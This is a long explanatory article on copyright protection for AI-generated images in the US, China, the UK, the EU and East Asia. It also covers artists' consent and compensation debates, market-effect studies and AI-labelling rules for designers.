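Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares his work to photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a portrait photograph of Oscar Wilde could have copyright even though a camera had produced it. A photographer does not make the sky or the passers-by, relies partly on luck, and throws away most of the pictures. Allen chose the subject, composition, colours and period style, and kept going until he had what he wanted. An ordinary holiday snapshot easily qualifies for copyright, so it seems odd to refuse it to someone who made hundreds of attempts. National Law Review points out that many artists, such as the action painter Jackson Pollock, also keep accidents they like.

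The U.S. Copyright Office's lawyers replied in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) that the photographer Napoleon Sarony had posed Oscar Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Copyright in a photograph covers only choices of this kind, as the dispute over Nike's picture of Michael Jordan showed. The Office's 2025 report had already answered the comparison with Jackson Pollock by noting that he chose his colours, decided how many layers to apply and used his own body to place the paint.

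The Office accepts that a work may contain random elements, but it objects that Midjourney determined nearly everything visible in the picture. One prompt in the court record, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. According to Midjourney's instructions, the system would randomise whatever users left out. The Office also found no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the last one.

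On these facts the Copyright Office has the better argument. Allen has described his prompts only in general terms, such as the tone, the genre and how lifelike the image should be. He has never disclosed the prompts themselves, because he thought that would be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody can check how much of the picture he specified.

The photography comparison may be more persuasive for newer tools. The Office's lawyers say the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that edit a picture in response to plain-language instructions. Suppose an illustrator tells such a model to move a lamp to the left, then to make the coat green, then to turn the woman's head towards the window. If the rest of the picture stays the same each time, the illustrator is revising one picture instead of getting a new, unpredictable one with each prompt. Like a photographer, she does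 not draw the folds of the coat herself. A court could find that she controlled enough of the picture to be its author, or that the model still determined the details.

Allen and the Copyright Office have both asked Judge William Martinez to decide the case without a trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated on 17 November 2026, describes their motions and mentions no ruling. The decision may be narrower than designers hope, because the Office argues that the judge should consider only whether its refusal was reasonable on the facts, and that even if Allen wins, the judge can only send the application back for another look.

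### What a person can add

Using AI as an assistant does not affect copyright. A photographer who uses it to remove a stranger from the background keeps the copyright in the photograph, and a film company that uses it to sharpen a scene keeps the copyright in the film. An illustrator who generates ten ideas for a composition and then paints her own picture owns the copyright in the painting.

Artists can also put their own drawings into a generator. Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with stems and rosebuds coming from the head, uploaded it to a generator and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the flowers were still clearly visible in the result. The US Copyright Office registered the work, *Rose Enigma*, in March 2023, but only for the human drawing that viewers could perceive in it. Kashtanova had excluded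 the realistic nose, lips, rosebuds and lighting from the claim.

The Office refused a similar application later that year for *Suryast*, an image the applicant had made by using an app to combine his own photograph with the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office decided that the app had determined how to combine the two pictures, and that the photograph was not clearly visible in the output. An artist who wants to keep her copyright therefore has to keep the generator's output close to her drawing, which limits what the generator can add.

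Selecting and arranging generated pictures can also create copyright. Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its images with Midjourney. The US Copyright Office first registered the book without knowing how the images were made. In February 2023 it cancelled that registration and issued a new one covering the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures. The images had no protection, although Kashtanova said making them had taken hundreds or thousands of prompts. A rival publisher could therefore reprint one of the pictures on its own, but could not copy the pages.

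Users who draw nothing themselves have come closest to owning an image by editing it region by region. Midjourney and other tools let them select part of a picture and regenerate only that part. The Office's 2025 report says that this can give users control over individual elements, unlike prompts alone, but that copyright depends in each case on whether the changes are creative enough.

The day after publishing the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, had generated a picture of a woman's face in fragments, then selected and regenerated areas of it about 35 times. The Office refused the application but accepted it after he sent a time-lapse recording of his work. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

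Keirsey's copyright covers the whole composition but no single fragment, so a competitor could probably reuse the cheese. Even this narrow registration matters because every part of the picture came from a generator. Keirsey decided where each part should go, whereas Allen could only accept or reject a complete picture before he began retouching it. This distinction may be hard to apply, since someone who asks a chatbot to change only the upper left corner is doing much the same as Keirsey.

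### Telling the Copyright Office

In March 2023 the Office issued guidance that requires applicants for registration to disclose AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it. They must briefly describe what the human author contributed and exclude the generated part from the claim. This duty is separate from any duty to tell the public or an online platform about the use of AI.

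The Office relies on section 409 of the Copyright Act, which lets it ask for any information that bears on the existence or ownership of a copyright. The Office applies the same rule to other material that an applicant cannot claim. For example, a publisher that adds an introduction and illustrations to a novel whose copyright has expired can register only the additions.

Applicants do not have to list their tools or estimate percentages in the disclosure, and the Office accepts descriptions as brief as "new artwork" for some works. It is harder to tell which uses of AI are too trivial to disclose. Using AI to remove a dust mark would presumably need no mention, while a generated sky that fills half a poster would. The Office has acknowledged that closer cases will arise, but it has not had to decide one in Allen's dispute, because the Midjourney image makes up most of his picture.

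Failing to disclose AI-generated material in a copyright application is risky. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office learned about it from news coverage of his prize. Courts normally presume that a registered copyright is valid, so the other side in a lawsuit has good reason to look for mistakes in the registration. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that another person created. An illustrator who sues over a picture could lose her registration in the same way if she has to hand over working files that show she knowingly failed to exclude AI-generated material.

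Disclosing AI use seldom seems to prevent registration. In January 2025, the Office reported that it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. A year later, it told the Colorado court that it had registered thousands of works created using AI.

### China

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture of a young woman that a man named Li had made with Stable Diffusion. A blogger named Liu had used it to illustrate a poem without his permission. The court found that Li had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and that the picture reflected his own intellectual work. It treated him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

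The U.S. Copyright Office would probably have refused to register Li's picture, since it regards repeated prompting as irrelevant. The Beijing court saw the same prompting as a series of personal choices. Its ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

Later claimants in China have had mixed results. A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, protected a Midjourney picture that its maker had revised with further prompts and Photoshop. But a court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the woman who had generated them could not show original records of the process or get Midjourney to produce them again. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a generated picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had offered only a reconstruction of the process, made after the dispute began.

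These decisions do not overturn the 2023 ruling. The courts still accept that a picture made from prompts can have copyright, but they require proof of the user's choices. By that standard, Allen might have won in China if he had disclosed his prompts.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects works "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as the author, and protection lasts 50 years from when the work was made. An image with no copyright owner in the United States may therefore have one in the UK.

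The provision does not specify whether the person who made the arrangements is the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the generator. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a judge held that the author of the images in an arcade pool game was its programmer, not the player who caused them to appear. The case does not settle the question for AI generators, because a user who writes a detailed prompt contributes more than a player who moves a pool cue. British courts also require a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and it is unclear how a work without a human author can meet that test.

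The government reviewed the provision in 2021 and kept it, because there was no case law on how it applied to AI and no clear evidence of what repeal would do. When it consulted again in December 2024, it indicated it would favour repeal unless there was evidence that the provision was useful. The provision still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. Relying on it is risky for designers whose work has to last, such as the mascot of a long-running children's series.

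### The European Union and East Asia

The EU has no equivalent provision. Member states surveyed in 2024 agreed that a purely AI-generated work cannot have copyright, and that an AI-assisted work may have it only if the human contribution to the creative process was significant.

The claimants lost in the few court rulings so far. A Czech court held that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, could not be the author of a picture of two people's hands signing a contract, and that the claimant who had asked it to make the picture for a website had not proved that he was the author. In February 2026 a local court in Munich refused to protect three logos made by prompting, though it accepted that a generated work could qualify if the user's creative choices dominated the result. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere in the EU, and the Court of Justice has not decided the question.

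Italy has a similar rule. Since October 2025, its copyright statute has protected only works of human intellect, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work.

South Korean guidance allows copyright only in what a person changes or arranges, which is close to the American position. Japan's 2024 guidelines are more open to prompting as a basis for copyright. The factors they list are the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later corrections.

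### A book cover

Suppose a publisher in Boston commissions a cover for a novel. A freelance designer uses a few prompts to generate the background, a marsh at dawn. She draws a girl carrying a lantern by hand and sets the title and the novelist's name in a standard font.

The artist can register her drawing of the girl because she made it without AI. She has to exclude the AI-generated marsh, which fills most of the cover. She cannot register the lettering because US law does not protect typefaces, titles or names.

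She might hope to register her arrangement of the three parts, as Kashtanova did with the comic, but the Office generally does not accept an arrangement of only two or three elements because it involves too little choice. A judge could be more generous toward an unusual layout, but the designer cannot count on that.

| Part of the cover | Can she register it? | Copyright the publisher receives | What a competitor may copy |
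|---|---|---|---|
| Generated marsh | No | None | The whole marsh, unless it reproduces somebody else's picture |
| Hand-drawn girl | Yes | All of it, if the assignment covers it | The idea of a girl with a lantern, but not this drawing |
| Typeset title and name | No | None | The font and the style of the lettering, as far as copyright is concerned |
| Arrangement of the three | Probably not | Probably none | Probably the general layout |

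The publisher's contract probably says that the designer assigns all copyright in the cover. In the United States, an assignment must be in writing and signed by the owner. The publisher receives copyright in the girl, which it can license for posters or foreign editions. It receives only a file of the marsh, which has no copyright to assign. The contract can still stop the designer from selling the marsh to another publisher, but it does not bind anyone else. If the contract also promises that she owns every part of the cover, she has broken that promise.

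Many providers say in their terms of use that users own their outputs, but a provider can give a user only the rights it has. If the marsh has no copyright under American law, neither the provider nor the designer can own one.

A competitor could therefore use an AI tool to remove the girl in seconds and use the marsh for its own novel. The publisher would have no copyright claim. Its best remaining argument would be that buyers might confuse the two books, but they are unlikely to identify a novel's publisher from a picture of a marsh at dawn. If the competitor left the girl in, the publisher could sue over her.

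Copying the marsh is not entirely safe for the competitor either, because the generator may have reproduced a photographer's memorised picture.

Copyright protection for the marsh picture on the cover could be different abroad. In the UK, the publisher might claim it as a computer-generated work if the designer counts as the person who made the arrangements for creating it and has assigned her rights. In Germany, the publisher would probably have no claim. In China, the outcome could depend on whether the designer can show how she made the picture.

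The designer could give the publisher more copyright protection by changing how she makes the background. If she sketched the reeds, channels and line of trees herself and used the sketch as a reference image, her drawing would be protected wherever it remained visible in the result. She could also paint over the generated marsh and own the copyright in what she added. Building the marsh from many separately generated pieces might give her the kind of copyright that Keirsey obtained, but a competitor could still copy a single heron or tree.

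## Is it fair to artists to use these tools?

Artists have a good case against the companies that trained generators on their pictures without asking. The case against a designer who uses such a generator is generally weaker, but it is strong when the generated picture replaces work that would otherwise have gone to an illustrator or photographer. A court ruling that training is lawful would not settle either question, because copyright covers only part of what artists object to.

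### Consent, credit and compensation

Artists often sum up their demands as the "3 Cs" of consent, credit and compensation. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. For image generators, it means developers should ask artists before training on their work, acknowledge them and pay them.

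The argument for consent is that artists normally decide how their work is used. An illustrator who licenses a drawing for a book cover decides who may use it, where, for how long and at what price. A developer that scrapes the drawing to train an image generator makes those decisions for her, and it is difficult to remove the drawing once the generator is trained. Credit matters because commissions tend to go to artists whose names people know, and a generated picture doesn't list the artists whose work shaped it. The argument for compensation is that developers sell products built from millions of human-made pictures, and these products compete with the people who made them.

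Kyi and colleagues interviewed seven visual artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. Almost all wanted developers to ask for consent to use their work, and all wanted payment. Many employees thought their salary was payment enough while they stayed in the job. A product designer didn't mind a company training on his work for clients, but would be angry if it used his personal projects. Some participants were comfortable with training only because the tools could not yet replace them, so they might not give the same permission a few years later.

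Consent also means little if people could lose their jobs for refusing. One programmer said that his employer owned his code and staff couldn't really object. A freelance illustrator may be in a similar position if her biggest client's standard contract starts to include a clause allowing AI training on her work.

The participants disagreed most about credit. Some thought they were too little known for it to matter, and others didn't want their names linked to pictures they couldn't control, such as far-right propaganda. The sample is too small and mixed to estimate what most artists think, but their answers suggest that naming every artist in the training data would not satisfy all of them.

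### What artists say in surveys

In an early survey of 459 artists, published in 2024, Juniper Lovato and colleagues found that many saw generative AI as a threat to artists and wanted developers to disclose their training data. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports about 250 artists' answers to similar questions. Of these artists, 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers and 46% saw them as a positive development for art, so some held both views. Most (81%) supported disclosure of training data.

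Opinions on ownership and payment were more divided. About 44% of the artists surveyed thought AI images in their style should belong to them, which goes well beyond what copyright protects, and 36% disagreed. Roughly a quarter preferred a share of revenue, 22% wanted neither payment nor commercial use, 20% would donate their work, and 9% preferred a flat fee.

Most creators in two recent surveys wanted an opt-in rule, under which developers may train on a work only if its owner has agreed. In Japan, the Freelance League surveyed 24,991 creators in October 2025, more than half of them illustrators. According to IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises* (2026), 61.6% preferred opt-in and another 26.6% wanted the law to ban training on protected works. In Britain, about 600 of the Association of Photographers' roughly 3,000 members answered its survey. PetaPixel's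 *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 85.3% wanted opt-in and 89.9% were not interested in licensing their pictures for training.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the fifth of artists who would once have donated their work. Attitudes may have hardened since then, but members of a professional association also have more to lose than artists in general.

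The public seems to have some sympathy for the artists' view. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima and Redmiles (2024) asked 432 laypeople who should count as the author and owner of AI images. Respondents most often chose the person who used the generator and the artists whose work it was trained on.

### The usual defences

Defenders of AI training often point out that every illustrator learned partly by studying other people's pictures, without asking or paying for each one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learning from a picture without permission is wrong in itself.

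The comparison with human learning is less convincing as a defence of what developers did, partly because a generator works on a far larger scale than any human imitator. Artists accept being copied by students partly because they were once students themselves, and because students often buy books, pay for classes and acknowledge their influences. The freedom to learn also matters because it lets people develop their abilities. A company that builds a commercial product needs a different justification, such as the benefit to its users.

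Some artists think that art depends on relationships between people. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, nine of whom disliked or strongly disliked generative AI. The participants saw their art as closely tied to their communities. They contrasted this with the development and use of generative AI, which they associated with the exploitation of workers.

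Posting a picture online is not clear consent to AI training, although some defend the tools on the grounds that the images were already public. People who post pictures accept that strangers will look at them, search engines will index them and students may imitate them. But illustrators have to post their work to get commissions, and before 2022 few could have expected anyone to use it to build a competitor. Shops, publishers and fans, rather than the artists, also posted many of the pictures. If publishing a picture counts as agreeing to training, artists can refuse only by keeping their work offline. The British photographers' survey found a 46% fall in the number of photographs that members showed publicly on their websites, which the association attributed mainly to worries about scraping.

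Developers can also argue that no single image contributes much. This is true of most pictures, and is a good reason to reject an illustrator's claim to own everything a generator makes. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output infringes an existing work if the generator could not have produced it without that work in its training data. Under this test, most pictures would not be infringed, because a generator that had never seen a particular picture of a lighthouse could still draw lighthouses. The test would still protect a photograph that the generator had memorised and reproduced.

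A developer may be able to do without any one picture, but it needs the pictures as a group. Someone who took one cent from each of a billion bank accounts would barely affect any of the owners and would still have taken $10 million. The comparison is imperfect because an artist whose picture is copied still has the picture, though she loses a possible fee and her say in how it is used. The small contribution of each image is therefore a better argument for paying artists collectively than for paying them nothing.

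The defence that matters most to designers is that one of them abstaining won't prevent the harm, because the developer has already trained the model and won't be affected by the loss of one subscription. The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered a similar argument about factory farming in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 orders another crate only after selling 25, so each customer has a one in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. On average, each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders.

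Suppose a developer would start licensing its training data if 10,000 customers left in protest. A customer who doesn't know how many others will leave might put the chance of tipping the decision at one in 10,000, so the expected benefit of leaving is a ten-thousandth of the benefit of licensing. Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objects that real supply chains have so much slack that the chance can be far smaller. His objection seems strong here, because a developer with millions of subscribers and plenty of investors' money can ignore a small boycott for years.

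One designer's choice can still make a clear difference to one illustrator. If a publisher has $800 for a cover and the designer generates the picture, an illustrator may miss out on that money, whatever other designers do. No illustrator loses anything if the designer generates a rough sketch to explain an idea, or a background texture that nobody would have paid for. A generator trained on licensed pictures addresses part of the complaint about consent, but the illustrator still loses the commission.

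### Artists who use generators, and people who gain access

Surveys differ widely on how many artists use AI. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, asking those recruited online for evidence such as a portfolio. About 85% of them never used generative AI in their work, and 99% disliked it. By contrast, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,033 creatives surveyed by the design marketplace Envato used AI every day.

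Both samples probably over-represent people with a stake in the answer. Jiang and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, and told participants that the study was about AI's effects on their workplaces. They acknowledge that this may have attracted critics. Envato sells digital tools to designers. Adobe also sells AI tools, and its report *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026) puts 41% of creatives in a "pragmatic middle" who are open to AI but not convinced by it.

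Some artists use generators for ideas, drafts or routine editing and think they can do so while respecting other artists. In the interviews by Kyi and colleagues, visual artists and designers preferred tools trained on licensed or public-domain images. Others use AI reluctantly. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), a study of Chinese digital painting, cites research in which market pressure led artists to adopt AI despite opposing it. One participant in the study by Jiang and colleagues had a boss who said employees had to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company. An employee in that position deserves less blame than the manager who gave the instruction.

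People who couldn't easily make pictures before have a stronger claim to these tools. *GenAssist* (2023) reports that blind and low-vision creators expected image generators to give them more autonomy than asking a sighted person to make a picture, and more choice than searching for one online. But they can't check the result by sight. For *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists* (2024), Raman and Brady interviewed six blind artists about tools that take text prompts, which may suit them, but produce pictures they can't see.

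Small organisations benefit too. If a village theatre has no budget for a poster and would otherwise have used clip art or plain text, generating one takes no work from an illustrator. The argument is weaker for a company that could afford an illustrator but wants to save money.

Disabled people are also among the artists who lose work. A quarter of Jiang and colleagues' respondents identified as disabled, and the researchers suggest that art may be a more accessible career for people shut out of ordinary employment. In the 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators, 60% of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's article *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026).

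The access argument supports making image generators available to people who need them, but it doesn't show that developers had to train the generators on work used without permission. CommonCanvas, for example, was trained on openly licensed pictures. A developer could reply that training only on licensed work would make tools worse or more expensive, but the developer could bear some of that burden.

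### Traditional imagery

Consent is harder to define when a picture draws on a community's tradition. In 1998 an Australian federal judge ruled on a fabric that copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist from Arnhem Land. The painting showed a place sacred to his clan. The textile company had admitted infringing his copyright, but the clan wanted rights of its own. The judge held that Bulun Bulun had a duty to the clan to protect the ritual knowledge in the painting, but that the clan did not own the copyright.

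Suppose a hotel prompts a generator for wallpaper in the style of an Aboriginal dot painting. The result may not resemble any particular painting closely enough to infringe, and the older designs it draws on may not be under copyright. Paying every artist in the training data would not be enough, because an individual artist may have no right to approve the use of sacred imagery. The generator may also mix designs from several peoples or use a restricted symbol as decoration without the hotel knowing.

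It can be hard to know whose permission to ask, because members of a community may disagree about who speaks for them and most artistic traditions have borrowed from each other. Requiring permission for every regional pattern would be unworkable and would restrict human artists as well. The case for asking is strongest for sacred or restricted imagery and for living traditions whose artists depend on selling their work. A hotel can avoid most of these problems by commissioning an artist from the community.

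Shared history can also make an image sensitive. Taylor and colleagues describe the reaction to an AI-completed version of Keith Haring's *Unfinished Painting*, posted in late 2023. Haring had left the canvas mostly empty to represent lives cut short by AIDS, and critics thought filling it in insulted him and others who had died. Licensing the training data would have done little to address their objection.

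### Effects on sales and posting

The best evidence on market effects comes from a large stock-image marketplace that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022, but kept them out of some categories because of legal worries about brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the changes in the two kinds of category. For example, if sales of ordinary photographs fell by 30% where AI images were allowed and by 2% where they were banned, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 28 percentage points. Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), an abstract for a talk by Goldberg, gives newer estimates.

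| Change after AI images arrived | May 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists who don't use AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | Fell substantially | −28% |

By the newer estimates, a category that used to sell 100 images would now sell about 182, about 72 of them made without AI. Buyers got more choice and the marketplace sold more images. The marketplace charges the same for every image and pays contributors 33% of the net price, so when artists sell fewer images, their income falls roughly in proportion. The researchers think weaker non-AI artists tended to leave. In the 2025 study, losses were larger for pictures without people.

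The estimates changed a lot in a year, so their direction is more reliable than their size. The method could also exaggerate the effect if photographers moved from the affected categories into the protected ones. According to Stanford's business school, Goldberg and Lam think their results may support some payment to the owners of training data, but not a ban on AI images.

Artists also post less when they have to compete with AI. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, after the NovelAI image generator launched in October 2022. By November, 22% of illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. Illustrators who didn't use AI reduced their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among those who linked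 to commercial pages such as paid subscriptions.

Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, and uploads fell most among artists who drew characters that AI users favoured. The researchers did not measure income, but bookmarks matter to it indirectly because many Pixiv artists make money by turning viewers into paying subscribers.

Some artists may post less out of protest. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The researchers attribute this mainly to what creators inferred from each policy about the platform's commitment to them.

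### Effects on commissions and jobs

The evidence on commissioned work is mixed. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, found that posts for image-creation jobs on a large freelance platform fell by 17% after image generators arrived. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found that orders and total revenue rose in an art-commission market after a powerful image model leaked online, while the average price fell, mostly because more people placed cheap personal orders. Established artists kept most of the market. Personal commissions, such as portraits of game characters, may therefore have grown while business clients cut back elsewhere.

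Official US data do not clearly show how many of the job losses in creative work are due to AI. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis by the data journalist Joseph Politano, who found that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, with some of the steepest losses in fields such as graphic design. That total also includes film, broadcasting and publishing, and it does not separate AI from other causes. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) compared artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, and found no clear short-run fall in earnings and an uncertain effect on employment. However, it measured exposure to language models, which may be a poor guide to how much illustrators compete with image generators.

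Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) argues that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing it. Part of its evidence is that job advertisements for creative professionals rose over six months, but these advertisements may not cover freelance work, which includes many illustration commissions.

In surveys, artists report larger losses:

| Group surveyed | Replies | Reported effect of AI |
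|---|---|---|
| UK illustrators, 2026 | 549 | 46% had lost work, up from 32% in 2025 |
| UK photographers, reported in January 2026 | About 600 | 58% had lost work |
| Professional visual artists, mostly North American, 2025–26 | 378 | 54% said it had reduced their income |
| Japanese freelance creators, October 2025 | 24,991 | 12% had lost income in the past year |

The Japanese figure may be lower partly because the question covered only one year and counted lost income, and an artist who loses a job to AI can make up the income with another job. Artists also can't always tell why a client stopped hiring them. The British photographers reported a 10% rise in income even though most said they had lost work. PetaPixel gives their losses as £34,900 each and £1,012 million in total, which implies about 29,000 photographers, so the total must be an extrapolation far beyond the 600 who replied.

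In the illustrators' survey, 62% had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board, and 36% had been asked to copy, revise or redraw AI images. Of those who had lost work and could estimate the cost, four in ten put it at £5,000 or more over the past year. The association also blames the weak economy and years of tight creative budgets. A few artists have gained. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers", because people valued handmade things.

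Forecasts deserve less weight than any of these measurements. UN News (2026) reports that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue and audiovisual creators 21%, but these forecasts don't cover illustration or design. Kyi and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a survey of industry executives, that AI would affect or replace more than 203,000 US entertainment jobs by 2026. Politano's total doesn't confirm that estimate, because it covers different industries and an affected job is not necessarily a lost one.

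### Opt-outs, licences and payments

Opt-outs leave most of the work to artists. They have to know that a developer is collecting pictures, find its opt-out procedure and repeat the process for each developer. When OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 in 2023, it asked artists to use a form to submit each picture they wanted excluded, with a description. At three minutes a picture, an illustrator with 600 drawings would need 30 hours for that one company, and the opt-outs would not affect models it had already trained.

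Large platforms can reduce the burden on artists by opting out on behalf of their users. In 2023 the start-up Spawning said that rightsholders had withdrawn about 80 million pictures from Stable Diffusion 3's training data, mostly through agreements with platforms. Even so, the work of an artist who has never heard of opting out stays in the training data by default.

Opt-in makes the developer responsible for getting permission, and the developer knows what it is collecting and profits from it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), from Sony's AI research company, treats consent and control as prerequisites for compensation and argues that people should be able to allow some uses and refuse others. An illustrator might allow a model that sorts photographs but refuse one that makes illustrations for sale. The main objection is that only rich companies, or those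 with their own picture libraries, could afford to get so many permissions. Smaller developers could use openly licensed pictures instead, though these would probably be less varied.

Collective licensing could make it easier to get artists' permission. An organisation that represents many artists negotiates one licence, collects the fee and divides it among them. GEMA, the German music society that sued OpenAI, proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay 30% of their net income from generative music. For pictures, such a licence would cover only the artists who joined, unless the law extended it to everyone. In that case artists would need a way to opt out, since nine in ten of the British photographers did not want to license their work for training.

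Payments to individual artists have been small where anyone has published figures. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) describes the Contributor Fund that the stock agency Shutterstock announced in 2022 to pay artists whose work had trained OpenAI's software. Adobe began its own bonus payments in 2023. Neither announcement promised artists a fixed price per picture. Reuters reported in 2024 that another stock site, Freepik, had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies for two to four cents each. At four cents, an artist with 300 pictures would receive $12 if the site passed on the whole fee.

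A share of revenue could be worth more, depending on who receives it. Suppose an image generator earns $100 million a year after costs and pays 30% of it to artists. Split equally, the $30 million would give a million artists $30 each, or 30,000 working illustrators $1,000 each. Even $1,000 is much less than many of the British illustrators said they had lost. Payment per picture would favour people with large portfolios, including stock photographers who upload thousands of similar shots. Payment for lost work would reach those whom AI has hurt most, but they would have to prove that AI caused the loss.

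## When must the use of AI be disclosed?

No law requires designers to disclose every use of AI. The EU requires visible labels mainly for realistic images that could mislead people, China requires labels on AI images more generally, and some US states have narrower rules. Game stores, prizes and conventions often ask for more than the law does, and some exclude AI-generated work. These duties are separate from disclosure to the U.S. Copyright Office when registering a work, and from whatever a client's contract requires.

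### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide image generators to mark the pictures in a form that software can read, and to offer a way to detect the mark. Viewers don't normally see the mark. An amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin' to Me*, 2026), so the duty now covers them too.

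People and companies that use generators professionally must visibly label deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind courts, interpret this definition broadly. A picture can count as a deep fake even if its subject doesn't exist, as long as it plausibly could, and even if the designer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A photorealistic style makes a picture more likely to count, but it also matters whether the expected audience would take it as authentic.

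Most illustration falls outside the definition of a deep fake. The Commission's examples of pictures that need no label include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, a cartoon version of an image of a historical event, and invented forests in a video game. An advertisement can also show a real car against a generated background without a label if it doesn't mislead people about the car. A generated product picture counts as a deep fake if it makes the product look better than it is, so a restaurant that generates photographs of its hamburgers may need to label them.

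A lighter rule applies to deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, such as a film with a digital replica of a dead actor. The maker still has to disclose the deep fake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), a gallery can put the notice in an exhibition leaflet or on the entrance ticket, and a film can put it in the credits. An ordinary deep fake normally needs a label on the picture itself, for example in the top right corner. Advertisements only sometimes qualify for the lighter rule, and the ordinary rule applies to pictures that are both creative and informative.

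The duty to label falls on whoever decides how to use the AI system. An advertising agency is responsible for its employees' work and for freelancers who work under its control. A client that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not responsible. By the same reasoning, a freelancer who chooses her own tools probably has to label the picture herself. Studios outside the EU are covered if they expect people in the EU to see their images. A studio that fine-tunes a generator and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider and has to mark the outputs.

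The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so a studio with a turnover of €400,000 risks at most €12,000. Nobody has to go back and label deep fakes made before 2 August.

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier to show compliance. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Black Forest Labs (which makes FLUX) and the advertising group Dentsu. Midjourney, Adobe and Stability AI were not on the list. They must still comply with the Act, but have to show it in another way.

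### China and the United States

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, are broader than the EU's. A generated image needs a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated", and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the service that made it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require services to keep the visible label on files that users download. A user can ask for a file without one, but then becomes responsible for labelling it. Anyone who publishes generated content online has to declare it. A generated image of a dragon, which needs no label in France, needs one in China because the rules have no equivalent of the EU's lighter treatment of art.

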